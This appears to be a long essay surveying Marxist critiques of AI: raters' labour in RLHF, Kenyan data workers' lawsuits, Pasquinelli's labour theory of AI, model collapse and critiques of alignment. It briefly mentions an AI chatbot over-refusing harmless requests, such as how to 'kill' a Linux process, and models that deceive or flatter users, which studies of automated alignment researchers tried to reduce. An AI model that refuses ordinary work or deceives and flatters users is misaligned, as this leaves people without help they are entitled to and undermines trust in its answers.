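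But the firm also needs the raters' judgement, which it can't write down. Researchers at Anthropic thought human feedback was most useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". The reward model stores the raters' judgement, much as record-playback stored a machinist's skill, so the firm can keep using it after their contract ends.

Anthropic gave its own raters more freedom in 2022. It let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not screen them for agreement. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues criticised this approach early on, in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024). They objected that it leaves ethical decisions to raters without a clear framework, and that the criteria are vague and conflict with each other. A chatbot trained too heavily for harmlessness may refuse to explain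 how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. A rater who picks the less harmful of two answers may still be approving a harmful one. They accept that RLHF has improved language models but deny that it is enough to make AI safe, as would many alignment researchers.

A Marxist can't easily make both complaints about the same company. If raters only follow instructions, the model gets the firm's values, but if they decide for themselves, the firm has given up some control. But Coyne describes how both could apply, when a firm presents its raters as independent while keeping most of the control, so that responsibility for harm seems to pass to them.

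The client at the top of the chain probably has the most influence. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024), based on interviews with 52 people who post data tasks on platforms such as Mechanical Turk, argues this because both platforms and workers depend on clients for their income. Workers may not know who the client is or what system they are working on, and they can hardly exercise authority over a system they can't identify. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* describes Kenyans who labelled data for the platform Remotasks, on projects with names like "Pillbox Bratwurst", without knowing that the platform belonged to Scale AI, a supplier to OpenAI and Meta.

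Guidelines also leave gaps. Chalkidis found that all the developers studied wanted models to be helpful, harmless and truthful, but rarely explained which aim should take priority when they conflict. The strike message involves such a conflict, and where the guidelines don't settle it, a rater has to decide or guess what the company would like. One of Perrigo's documents records a Sama worker asking OpenAI's researchers how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, but the document includes no reply.

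A firm that screens raters for agreement is trying to make them interchangeable. If it succeeded, the strong claim that labour shapes AI would fail for raters and hold only for the few people who write the guidelines. Coyne notes that raters often disagree, so the screening has not fully worked. Researchers could test the claim directly by giving the same guidelines to well-paid and badly paid raters and comparing the resulting models.

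### The Data Workers' Inquiry

In April 1880 *La Revue Socialiste* published a questionnaire by Marx that asked French workers for "exact and positive knowledge" of their conditions. The Data Workers' Inquiry adapts the idea to AI by having data workers study their own workplaces with their colleagues. They choose the questions and the form of the results, which include comics, films and podcasts. It presents the work of 19 data workers from Venezuela, Kenya, Syria, Brazil, France and Germany.

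The method is close to Alquati's co-research at Olivetti, and *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika and colleagues, 2025) sets it out in detail. The method also changed with use. The project started with 20 set questions, according to the organisers' reflections, published by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. One worker pointed out that asking colleagues about their pay was redundant, since they all earned about the same. In later projects, the organisers encouraged workers to write their own questions.

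Sachenbacher's *Reclaiming Scientific Inquiry as a Tool for Workers' Struggle* summarises findings that employers routinely withheld wages, deliberately recruited vulnerable people, and controlled them with performance targets and secrecy agreements. Many workers suffered trauma and isolation, and established unions gave them no significant support. Privacy International describes similar controls on labelling platforms. Workers in Venezuela and Colombia have reported strict timers, with unfinished tasks reassigned when the time runs out. These timers set the pace for people working at home much as the conveyor did for workers at Olivetti.

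The nineteen people chose to join a politically committed project, so they are not a representative sample. Their reports are good evidence of how control over data work operates but weak evidence of how common each abuse is.

Sachenbacher, a former member of the research team, writes that he both defended and questioned the use of a Marxist framework from the beginning. Some of his doubts are practical, because Marx's factory workers shared a building, whereas data workers are spread over many countries, compete with each other and have to fight under separate national laws. He also has a theoretical doubt, as he suspects that AI mostly redistributes value that workers elsewhere have produced. He concludes that the framework needs continual revision but that the conflict between capital and labour is still decisive.

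He goes too far in arguing that insecure, isolated work is structurally necessary for AI firms because it helps to protect profits that heavy investment threatens. Data work seems too cheap for this to be true of the developers. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, cites an estimate that the whole data labelling market was worth $1.2 billion in 2024, about a quarter of 1% of what Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to spend in 2026. Doubling data workers' wages would barely affect the developers' costs, but it would matter to a labelling contractor. Arends reports a count by the Dutch research group SOMO of almost 500 companies that now collect or label data for AI, and a contractor that pays more than its rivals may lose its clients.

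He also describes generative AI as useful mainly for routine tasks such as e-mails and summaries. That description was out of date by 2026, as the doubled output of the software company's developers suggests, but his findings on working conditions don't depend on it.

### Unions and lawsuits

The best-documented dispute also comes from Nairobi. Most of the workers involved moderated Facebook posts rather than training chatbots, but Sama employed them under similar arrangements. Their case depends on whether a client is responsible for its contractor's workers.

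Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, and 43 more moderators brought a case in March 2023. Workers also formed the African Content Moderators Union that year. A documentary by Mathenge in *Data Workers Organizing* covers the union's origins at Sama. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it, but the Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024.

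The government then moved to change the law. Business Day's *Inside Kenya's hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that a bill with new rules on responsibility for outsourced workers appeared less than two months after the ruling. In December 2024 President William Ruto recalled that Sama had come to him about its legal troubles, and announced that "nobody will take you to court again on any matter", although parliament was still debating the bill. Business groups wanted responsibility to rest mainly with the outsourcing company, while the workers wanted it to extend to firms that control or benefit from their work. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and in late September it was awaiting the president's assent.

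Meanwhile, the jobs were disappearing. Sama had stopped content moderation in 2023 to focus on labelling images. In April 2026 it laid off 1,108 people in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta (Capital FM, *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit*, 2026). Arends interviewed one of them, a night worker under the name Grace, whose team had trained the AI in Meta's camera glasses. She said managers blamed a Swedish newspaper's report about the intimate scenes the glasses recorded. In November TIME (2026) reported that Sama was going into liquidation.

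The lawsuits continued. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) describes a case that came before the Nairobi labour court on 19 October. The moderators accuse Meta, Sama and a second contractor of human trafficking, unlawful dismissal and union-busting, among other things. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that another 30 former moderators are claiming 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each. The courts have yet to rule on these allegations. If Sama has little money left, a judgment against it alone will be worth little, so the workers' compensation depends heavily on whether Meta is held liable. Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for the workers and stricter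 rules for outsourcing.

Data workers have also organised outside the courts. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) describes how Kenya's Data Labelers Association campaigns against low pay in AI training. In June 2026 the association joined other labour groups in demanding a binding international convention on platform work. HapaKenya's *Kenyan gig workers demand Global protections at Geneva ILO Summit* (2026) lists their demands, which include employee status and extra pay when companies train AI on workers' personal data. In the United States, the contractor Appen dismissed a group of AI raters and later took them back. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute saw the dismissals as part of a pattern of swift retaliation in the industry. On 2 December, Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* on the launch of Data Workers United, which aims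 to connect data workers across countries and support them in disputes.

### Experts, written principles and automated researchers

These organisations are trying to bargain over work that is changing quickly. As models improved, correcting their answers took more expertise, so developers began to hire doctors, lawyers and other specialists. Privacy International reports pay of $10 to $25 an hour for American labellers and as little as $2 for Kenyans doing the same type of work. It also found that language experts were paid $23 an hour for Finnish and $5.64 for Bulgarian. Babbage described the practice of paying for exactly the skill each step requires, but the difference between Finnish and Bulgarian probably has more to do with wages in the two countries than with the difficulty of the languages.

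The firms between developers and workers can be very valuable. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive. OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale, and Fortune (2025) reports concerns that Meta might learn through Scale what its rivals were developing. Labelling tasks reveal a developer's plans, which helps explain the code names and secrecy agreements.

For simpler judgements, developers increasingly use a model instead of human raters. Anthropic's early version of this method asked the model which of two answers was less harmful, and told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would say. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that rating by a model costs a tenth as much as human rating.

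In the strike example, one written principle against helping with illegal acts could replace the ten raters. Coyne points out that the designers' judgement then enters through the principle, while the model interprets its wording based on its pretraining text, which people mostly wrote without pay. Without raters, there would be no seven-to-three split to show disagreement. But a company can publish its principles, and outsiders can dispute a written principle more easily than ten raters' choices. In one variant, a representative group of outsiders chooses the principles.

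In mathematics and coding at least, programs that check answers further reduce the need for human raters. Companies have also begun to automate alignment research. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, a study of AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic. In small open models, the agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

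"Well-characterized" matters here because the agents had failures they could measure. Deciding which research is worth doing appears to be harder for models. In another August paper, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose between the two safety proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model matched the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models in November, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

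Describing alignment as the work of badly paid raters therefore fits 2022 better than 2026. Gray and Suri's prediction has held up so far, because developers still need people to write principles, supply difficult problems and choose research questions. But a labeller in Nairobi who loses her job does not become a doctor who checks medical answers, and the new tasks may employ far fewer people. Outsiders can't count these workers, because developers have stopped describing how they collect human feedback. Chalkidis warns that this lack of disclosure hides the labour involved, and it would also hide a fall in the number of workers.

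Raters had some bargaining power while developers needed new ratings from them, and they lose it as models take over the rating. In Marxist terms, reward models and datasets still contain the raters' past work, but the raters cannot stop that work from being used by going on strike, just as the mechanics who built a loom cannot stop the loom. The experts and researchers who remain are in a stronger position, at least until models can do their work too.

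## Pasquinelli's labour theory of AI, 2023–2026

Matteo Pasquinelli, a philosopher at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, thinks that all AI stores people's work, much as a reward model stores its raters' judgement. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023) he argues that the "inner code" of AI is "the intelligence of labour and social relations" (quoted in Levant, *Matteo Pasquinelli’s The Eye of the Master*), and that AI does not imitate the brain.

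The book reaches this thesis in four steps:

1. Machines copy a division of labour, as Babbage argued. Pasquinelli finds step-by-step procedures long before factories existed, for example in the Agnicayana, a Hindu ritual for building an altar.
2. Computing began as the automation of divided mental work, with Babbage's Difference Engine.
3. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI, took their mathematics partly from psychologists who measured mental ability.
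4. Machine learning automates the making of machines. An engineer has to design a loom for weaving and a lathe for cutting metal, but one method of training can produce a model that translates, describes pictures or moves a robot arm. Pasquinelli calls this "the automation of automation".

The first three steps are historical claims that can be checked against documents. The thesis is a claim about what AI is. Pasquinelli holds that a large model contains the division of labour of a whole society and gets its abilities from it. This could be wrong even if the history is right, since inventions often develop beyond their origins.

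### The perceptron and mental tests

Most early AI researchers tried to write rules for a program to follow, which works badly for many ordinary skills. Tarnoff (2025), in *The Labor Theory of AI*, remarks that he could give exact directions to a house but could not explain as exactly how to drive. In 1957 the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, which learned from examples instead. The US Navy funded it, hoping it would recognise enemy ships.

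In *The Social Dialectics of AI*, Omodeo describes the first prototype, the Mark I. Its camera had a 20-by-20 grid of light sensors. Their signals went to a layer of "association units" and then to response units, which put the picture into one of two classes. In simplified terms, the machine multiplied each signal by a weight, added up the results and answered "ship" if the total passed a threshold. After a wrong answer, it changed the weights slightly. A language model does the same with billions of weights in many layers.

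Mental testers had already treated people as points in a space. The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well on one test tended to do well on others, and he summarised their scores in a single factor, which he called general intelligence. A child with ten test scores is a point in a space of ten dimensions, as a picture on the Mark I is a point in a space of 400. Rosenblatt knew this kind of statistics from his training, and Pasquinelli argues that he applied it to images instead of minds. Pasquinelli also believes that AI inherited the purpose of mental testing, which he takes to be ranking people by class, race and gender, and that the bias of AI systems continues this ranking.

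The borrowing is plausible, but it is much harder to believe that the purpose was inherited too. Spearman's method measures what a set of scores has in common and needs no right answers, whereas the perceptron is adjusted until it gives the right answers that somebody has supplied. The perceptron's closest mathematical relative may be a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1936 for distinguishing species of iris by their petal and sepal measurements. Fisher's article appeared in the *Annals of Eugenics*, so Pasquinelli is right that these methods were associated with eugenics, but the method also works for classifying flowers, which serves no eugenic purpose. If a hiring model discriminates against women because a firm's past hiring did, any technique that fitted those records closely would do the same.

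Pasquinelli has a better case against the popular view that AI copies the brain. Omodeo explains that when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons mathematically in 1943, they drew on an analogy with electrical circuits. Engineers who then built artificial neurons were copying a description that already treated the brain as a machine.

### From the factory to the neural network

Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, points out a gap between the book's two halves. The first is about factories, while the second is about scientists such as Rosenblatt and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought of the mind as a kind of market. Pasquinelli can name the workers whose job the Difference Engine imitated, but he can't do the same for the perceptron. Kohlbry concludes that the perceptron's history does not explain how relations of production drive technology.

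Pasquinelli links the division of labour to neural networks by arguing that it spread from the factory to whole societies and became too complicated for rules, so managers needed tools that could find patterns. This explains why firms wanted neural networks once they had enough data to train them, but that was half a century after Rosenblatt's perceptron.

Tarnoff also objects that the first electronic computers served armies rather than employers. Governments wanted them for breaking codes, aiming artillery and designing the hydrogen bomb, and companies adopted them later. This is a good reply to the view that computers exist to discipline workers, but a weaker one to Pasquinelli's second step. Before the US Army had electronic machines, it employed people called "computers", many of them women, to calculate artillery tables by hand. Engineers built the ENIAC to take over their calculations,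 so even this military machine was modelled on divided mental work.

The first step is harder to defend for machine learning. Pasquinelli writes that labour has to become mechanical before machinery can replace it, but nobody made translation mechanical before language models learned to translate. Translators worked as they always had, and developers trained models on their translations. Firms did divide data labelling into tiny tasks, but those tasks are steps in building a model, and the finished model does not carry them out.

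Tarnoff makes a related point about Pasquinelli's title. A factory owner in Babbage's day could watch the work, but nobody can follow the calculations inside a large model, so "not even the master can see inside". An owner can profit from a machine without understanding it, and few mill owners could have designed a spinning mule, but somebody had to understand the mule to build it. By contrast, the developers of a neural network design the training, which produces a solution that other researchers then try to interpret.

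In *30-Second Book Review No.3*, Hall complains that the book settles the politics of AI in advance. The review is a mock prompt that tells a chatbot to start from a nineteenth-century theory and repeat the familiar words of the left. A remark in Pasquinelli's later work, that all knowledge is "a division of labour at large", gives the complaint some support. If so, a model of a molecule is also a model of the division of labour, and no AI system could count against the theory.

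If the words of the thesis have their usual meaning, some systems count against it. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Engineers worked to build it, but it extracted nothing from records of other people's games. The thesis fits language models far better than AI in general.

Levant is more sympathetic. Levant thinks Pasquinelli adds hope to Steinhoff's account of AI as a means of controlling workers and extracting surplus value, because workers whose knowledge is built into the machine have a reason to reclaim it. Levant then asks whether human intelligence also has a social origin. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky held that people learn to think by absorbing the practices of those around them. If that is right, a social origin does not distinguish AI from people. Nor does it limit what AI can do,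 since people may go on to do things that those who taught them could not.

### Four explanations of automation

Pasquinelli broadened the theory in the Deutscher Memorial Prize lecture, which he gave in London in November 2025 and published in 2026. He sorts existing theories of automation into four kinds and finds a counterpart in AI for each.

| Kind of theory | What explains the machine | Example | Counterpart in AI |
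|---|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | resistance by workers, and conflicts of class, gender and race | machines that owners brought in against strikes | "microworkers", who do small, badly paid tasks online |
| Labour | the way people had already divided the work | Babbage's Difference Engine | patterns of cooperation across society |
| Metric | the instruments that measured the work | the factory clock, which Babbage adapted for calculation | mental tests, which Rosenblatt adapted |
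| Value | the pursuit of surplus value, which selects some inventions over others | steam power in British cotton mills | "vector capital" |

The steam example comes from the historian Andreas Malm, who argues that steam replaced water power although it was neither cheaper nor more productive. Steam let owners move their mills to towns and keep them running by the clock. If Malm is right about the costs, this is better evidence than anything in the history of AI that relations of production determine which technology is adopted.

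Pasquinelli wants to unite the four theories in an "organic" theory. He also says that a theory of automation should explain why it takes one form rather than another, but the theories he combines can disagree about this. For the automatic machine tool, a labour theory would lead us to expect record-playback, which copied the machinist's movements, while a standpoint theory would lead us to expect numerical control, which promised managers a way to bypass the machinist. A combined theory needs an account of which cause prevails, and Pasquinelli doesn't give one. For lack of space, he also leaves out theories that treat the state as a driver of innovation, which is a large omission given that the Air Force paid for numerical control and the Navy for the perceptron.

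### Tokens and vector capital

Pasquinelli's most original proposal in the lecture is to use tokens as units for measuring "microtasks", the small pieces of work that AI both extracts from people and automates. A token is a fragment of text, often part of a word, and companies charge for their models by the token. He adds that workers now have to buy tokens to work, and so pay to automate part of their own jobs. This is true of many freelancers, but the software company that ordered its engineers to double their output paid for the tokens itself.

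Tokens are a billing unit, like kilowatt-hours, and they measure labour badly. A 300-token reply may be a birthday greeting that would take a person two minutes to write, or the diagnosis of a software fault that would take a day. A developer can also change how a model splits text, so that the same passage uses fewer tokens.

Models represent each token as a vector, or list of numbers, and words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy had used "eigencapital" for a list of numbers that summarizes a person's standing, somewhat like a very detailed credit score. Pasquinelli applies the word to models, as another name for vector capital, and defines it as the ratio of a model's parameters (roughly, its weights) to the size of its dataset. He calls this ratio an index of how far living knowledge has become machine knowledge, and connects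 it with the calculation of relative surplus value.

The ratio is easy to work out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained two very small models on the same collection of children's stories. They also give the amount of text used to train three generations of Meta's Llama. The table uses a model of about 70 billion parameters from each generation.

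| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, children's stories | 9 million | 470 million | 0.019 |
| Small Llama 2, children's stories | 125 million | 470 million | 0.27 |
| Llama 1 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.046 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 0.035 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 0.0047 |

The two small models learned from the same stories, yet the ratio is 14 times higher for one than for the other. OpenAI's models wrote those stories, so hardly any living knowledge went directly into either small model. Among the large models, the ratio fell by nine tenths while the models became much better. The measure also gives a small model that writes stories at a kindergarten level nearly 60 times the vector capital of Llama 3.

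The ratio of parameters to tokens does reflect a business decision, but not the one Pasquinelli has in mind. Training compute grows roughly with parameters multiplied by tokens, while the compute needed to answer a user grows with parameters alone. A developer could train 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, or 35 billion on 4 trillion, for about the same money. The second model has a quarter of the ratio and costs half as much to run, so it makes sense for a company that expects many customers. None of this involves wages or hours of work, which are needed to calculate surplus value. The organic composition of capital would be a better starting point, since it compares two sums of money.

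### Model collapse

Pasquinelli also argues in the lecture that automation is "never autonomous", because machines depend on living labour to keep up with a changing society. His main evidence from AI is model collapse, the decline in quality when developers train models on the output of earlier models. He compares this to the falling rate of profit, in which capital loses the source of its profit as machines replace workers. In his view, models similarly lose the source of their ability as machine-written text fills the internet. He thinks that language models are already struggling for this reason and that the social order of AI has begun to decline.

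The best-known evidence comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They took a small language model of 125 million parameters and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. Then they had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

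Rare things disappear first. If one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease and a model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease. In that case, no later model can learn about it from this source.

The result depends on discarding the original data. Shumailov and colleagues measured quality by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next word, so lower is better. When they used no original data after the first round, they described the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they kept a random tenth of the original data in each round, the loss was minor.

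Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept all the old data and added each generation's output to it. Their language models then got no worse, and sometimes improved. (Their image models did get slightly worse, and stopped drawing details such as glasses.) They also explained the difference with a simple mathematical model. If each generation's data replace the last, every round adds the same dose of error, so after 100 rounds the error from retraining is 100 doses. If data accumulate, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² of a dose:

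1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

The total never exceeds 1.64 doses, however long the process goes on.

Researchers still disagree, partly because they mean different things by collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. They think the catastrophic versions rest on unrealistic assumptions, but they take the loss of rare material seriously. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent. By contrast, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that collapse can persist when real and synthetic data are mixed, and an argument that accumulation only delays it. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable for models that train only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) gives a counterexample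 in which a model learns only from another model's output but stays sound because the other model has stable sources.

The distinction between old and new human work is important for Pasquinelli's argument. The experiments show that developers should keep the human text they already have, which takes little more than disk space. In Marx's terms, that text is past labour, like a loom. The claim that automation needs living labour implies that models need a steady supply of new text. They do need it to know about recent events, but it does not follow that their abilities decay without it. The models of 2026 are far better than those of 2024, although developers now use much more synthetic data.

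### Answers that a machine can check

Part of the explanation is that developers don't train on everything a model writes. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a grid of other numbers. With one attempt, it was accurate to within 1% in 20.2% of cases. When it produced 50 candidates, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases, but the model could not pick out the good answers, as the candidate it rated highest was that accurate in only 19.2% of cases.

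Even an imperfect checker can leave right answers in the majority. Suppose 75 of 100 generated answers are wrong, and a checker keeps 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. That leaves 20 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If the checker keeps a share φ of right answers and ψ of wrong ones, right answers outnumber wrong ones as long as the error rate is below 1 / (1 + ψ/φ). This threshold is 50% without a checker and 80% with the one in the example. Feng and colleagues proved that, in an idealised case with two possible answers and unlimited data, a model trained on the selected answers is perfectly accurate below the threshold and always wrong above it.

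*SynthSentry* (2026) points out that such remedies assume that a developer controls the process, knows which model wrote the text or has correct labels, and that none of these may hold for text from the open internet. Mathematics is much more favourable because a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude, the company's model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, specifies where a certain function equals zero, and so describes how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language. The proof followed hundreds of other AI results that autumn,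 including 706 that OpenAI released at once. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed the proof within a day.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that machines copy work that people have already divided and made mechanical. Mathematicians had no finished proof for Claude to copy. Alessandro Maria Masullo's draft of about 900 pages, written without AI, is still incomplete. Proofs of this kind also do not degrade as synthetic data, because a proof that passes the checker is as correct in the tenth generation as in the first.

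The best reply is that Claude had a great deal of human mathematics to work with. According to Alpöge's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge chose the approach and found the right setting for it. The argument descends from one that the mathematician Stepanov used on a related problem. The code also builds directly on Mathlib, a mathematics library that people wrote in Lean over many years. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who saw many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement but "completely different ingredients" in Claude's. His colleague James Maynard thinks it is too early to tell how much of Claude's proof is new.

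Even if every technique turns out to be old, it doesn't follow that AI merely rearranges other people's labour. Human mathematicians also build on Riemann and Stepanov, and nobody concludes this about them. Mathlib and the journals show that AI rests on past work, but not that it needs as much living work as before, and Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Pasquinelli's claim about living labour is easier to defend for tasks where nobody can write a program to check the result, as in the strike example. The newsletter *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that a model can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to work for anything one can definitely test.

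The proof does not affect Pasquinelli's argument about ownership. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, so a mathematician elsewhere could not have done the same work with that tool. According to Mint, Alpöge asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce the result, because the company was about to list its shares. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, has not decided whether to give him the prize, because it wrote the rules before such AI existed. Under a labour theory of AI, the people who wrote Mathlib would have a claim to part of the prize.

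## Whose values? The Marxist case against alignment, 2023–2026

Pasquinelli's theory is about where AI gets its abilities. Other Marxists ask whose purposes those abilities serve, and they accuse alignment researchers of avoiding the question.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter that became an early target for Marxist critics. The signatories called on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked whether "we" should risk losing control of our civilisation. The institute also wanted more public money for research on aligning AI with human values. Its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, called alignment the most important problem humanity would ever have to solve.

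The Marxist reply begins with the words "we" and "human". In full, it has four premises:

1. Humanity consists of classes with opposed interests, so "human values" names no single target.
2. Whoever owns an AI system picks its target.
3. People who call the choice of target a technical problem hide the fact that somebody made it.
4. When the system does harm, people blame the machine instead of its owners, which is a case of fetishism.

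If all four hold, research on aligning AI with human values helps owners pursue their own values under a more respectable name.

The strike request supports the first premise. The warehouse worker wants the chatbot to draft her message and her employer wants it to refuse, so no answer suits both. But neither wants it to tell a stranger how to make nerve gas. Marx and Engels wrote in *The Communist Manifesto* (1848) that class struggles can end in "the common ruin of the contending classes". Opposed classes can share the goal of avoiding common ruin, which was the goal the signatories cared about most. The premise therefore rules out a single target for everything a chatbot does, but nearly everyone may still share some targets.

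LaCroix reaches much the same premise without mentioning class. If each person had a 99% chance of accepting a specific rule for a chatbot, independently of everyone else, a group of 100 would accept it unanimously 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 about once in 23,000 times. LaCroix concludes that everybody shares either no values at all or only ones as vague as "justice" and "welfare", which developers can't train on. But a chatbot's rules, like laws, don't need unanimous support.

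Marxists add that the disagreements have a pattern, because what people own affects what they want from a rule about strikes. Yet many workers oppose strikes. Marxists can answer that these workers may be mistaken about their interests. If so, asking people what they want does not reveal their interests, and Marxists need another way to identify them. Alignment researchers have the same difficulty when they use a rater's preference as a proxy for what is good for the user.

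The second premise comes close to describing how the business works, although laws and customers limit the owner's choice. But a company can choose how its model should behave and still fail to get that behaviour, which is why it needs alignment research.

### Two tests for an ethical question

&&&'s *The Questions Concerning the Ethics of AI* (2026), an essay in an online magazine of art and theory, takes the most uncompromising position. It tests whether an ethical question about technology takes the existing economic order for granted, and whether the question would lose its point if society owned the means of production in common. If both are true, the essay argues, the question belongs to "bourgeois morality", which presents the norms of one class as universal truths.

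The essay's best example is fairness in hiring software. Researchers try to keep programs from rejecting qualified women or members of minorities, but they seldom ask why people have to compete for wages. &&& argues that the problem would no longer arise in its current form if workers owned their workplaces and organised work according to need.

The qualifier "in its current form" is important. A hospital that belonged to everyone might still have more applicants than places for trainee surgeons, and a program that helped choose among them could still be biased against women. The stakes would be lower, since rejected applicants would not risk poverty, but someone would still have to check the program for bias.

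The essay treats accountability in a similar way. When an AI system causes harm, its owner has to justify itself to some authority, usually a court. Since capitalism also produced the courts, &&& sees no outside position from which to judge, except "the court of history". Marx was less absolute. In *Capital*, he wrote that Leonard Horner, a factory inspector who took mill owners to court as an official of a capitalist state, had done the English working class an undying service.

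On alignment, &&& quotes IBM's website, which gives the example of a chatbot that may or may not explain how to manufacture a weapon. The essay calls a refusal to explain a "moral-technical patch" because it controls what one user can learn but leaves alone the arms industry and the conflicts that make people want weapons. The criticism is fair, though a patch can still be worth having. However, the quotation is odd evidence for the third premise, because IBM is open about who chooses the target. It says the model's response depends on "the alignment defined by its creators".

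The essay complains that alignment research treats the isolated individual as the bearer of values. This approach can miss harm to the relationships between people. If a chatbot answered warehouse workers' questions about shifts and pay so well that they stopped asking each other, each worker might rate it highly. But they would lose some of the familiarity and trust that a strike needs, and their individual ratings would not record that loss.

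The first test is too easy to fail, because leaving property out of a question matters only if property affects the answer. A researcher can ask how to stop a boiler from exploding without mentioning who owns it, and this does not mean the researcher approves of the owner. Medical questions about cancer would also fail the test.

The second test is better because it identifies problems that property causes, but &&& does not apply it to alignment. It argues instead that the interest of all humanity is "necessarily socialist", because no other mode of production includes humanity as a whole, and that the only real alignment problem is therefore whether a technology serves socialism. This argument begs the question, which is what the essay accuses alignment researchers of doing.

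Even a convinced socialist would have to specify what socialism requires in a form that developers could use for training. For example, they would have to decide whether a chatbot should help workers strike at a publicly owned factory. In 1962, Soviet troops killed more than 20 people during a strike in Novocherkassk, when Soviet factories officially belonged to the people. Most Marxists today would side with the strikers and deny that the workers really owned anything, but they would still have to write a rule for when the chatbot should help strikers.

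Friedrich Engels, Marx's closest collaborator, thought that some problems of control would outlast capitalism. In *On Authority*, a short article from the early 1870s, he imagined a cotton mill taken over by its workers. They would still have to start, stop and keep pace together, because the machinery required it. He called this a despotism "independent of all social organisation". Engels was arguing with anarchists and had reason to exaggerate, but his point directly answers the second test.

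### Is the fear of AI a kind of fetishism?

Critics of the Future of Life Institute's letter who draw on Marx have concentrated on the fourth premise. They make three objections.

People imagine AI has a will of its own. Marx played with a similar idea when he described the automatic factory as a monster with "demonic power", and in the 1980s many users talked about their home computers as if they were alive. People who can't follow how a machine works find it easier to give it a personality.

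The critics also deny that AI development is out of control. In their view, a small minority still controls it, and most of humanity never did. They rely on the political theorist Langdon Winner, whose *Autonomous Technology* (1977) examines the old belief that technology follows its own course. Winner pointed out that industrialisation always has industrialists behind it. Today governments write national AI strategies and restrict chip exports. Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince, set out to build Neom, a region of new cities with services run by algorithms, and decided how fast the project should go.

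Their last objection is that better algorithms and better ethical principles can't solve a political problem. They recommend public participation. In San Francisco in 2022, for example, protests stopped a plan to let the police use robots armed with explosives.

The argument about minorities is a useful correction to the claim that "humanity" has lost control. But the signatories blamed an "out-of-control race" between labs, and they would probably not have asked the labs to pause if they thought nobody could stop.

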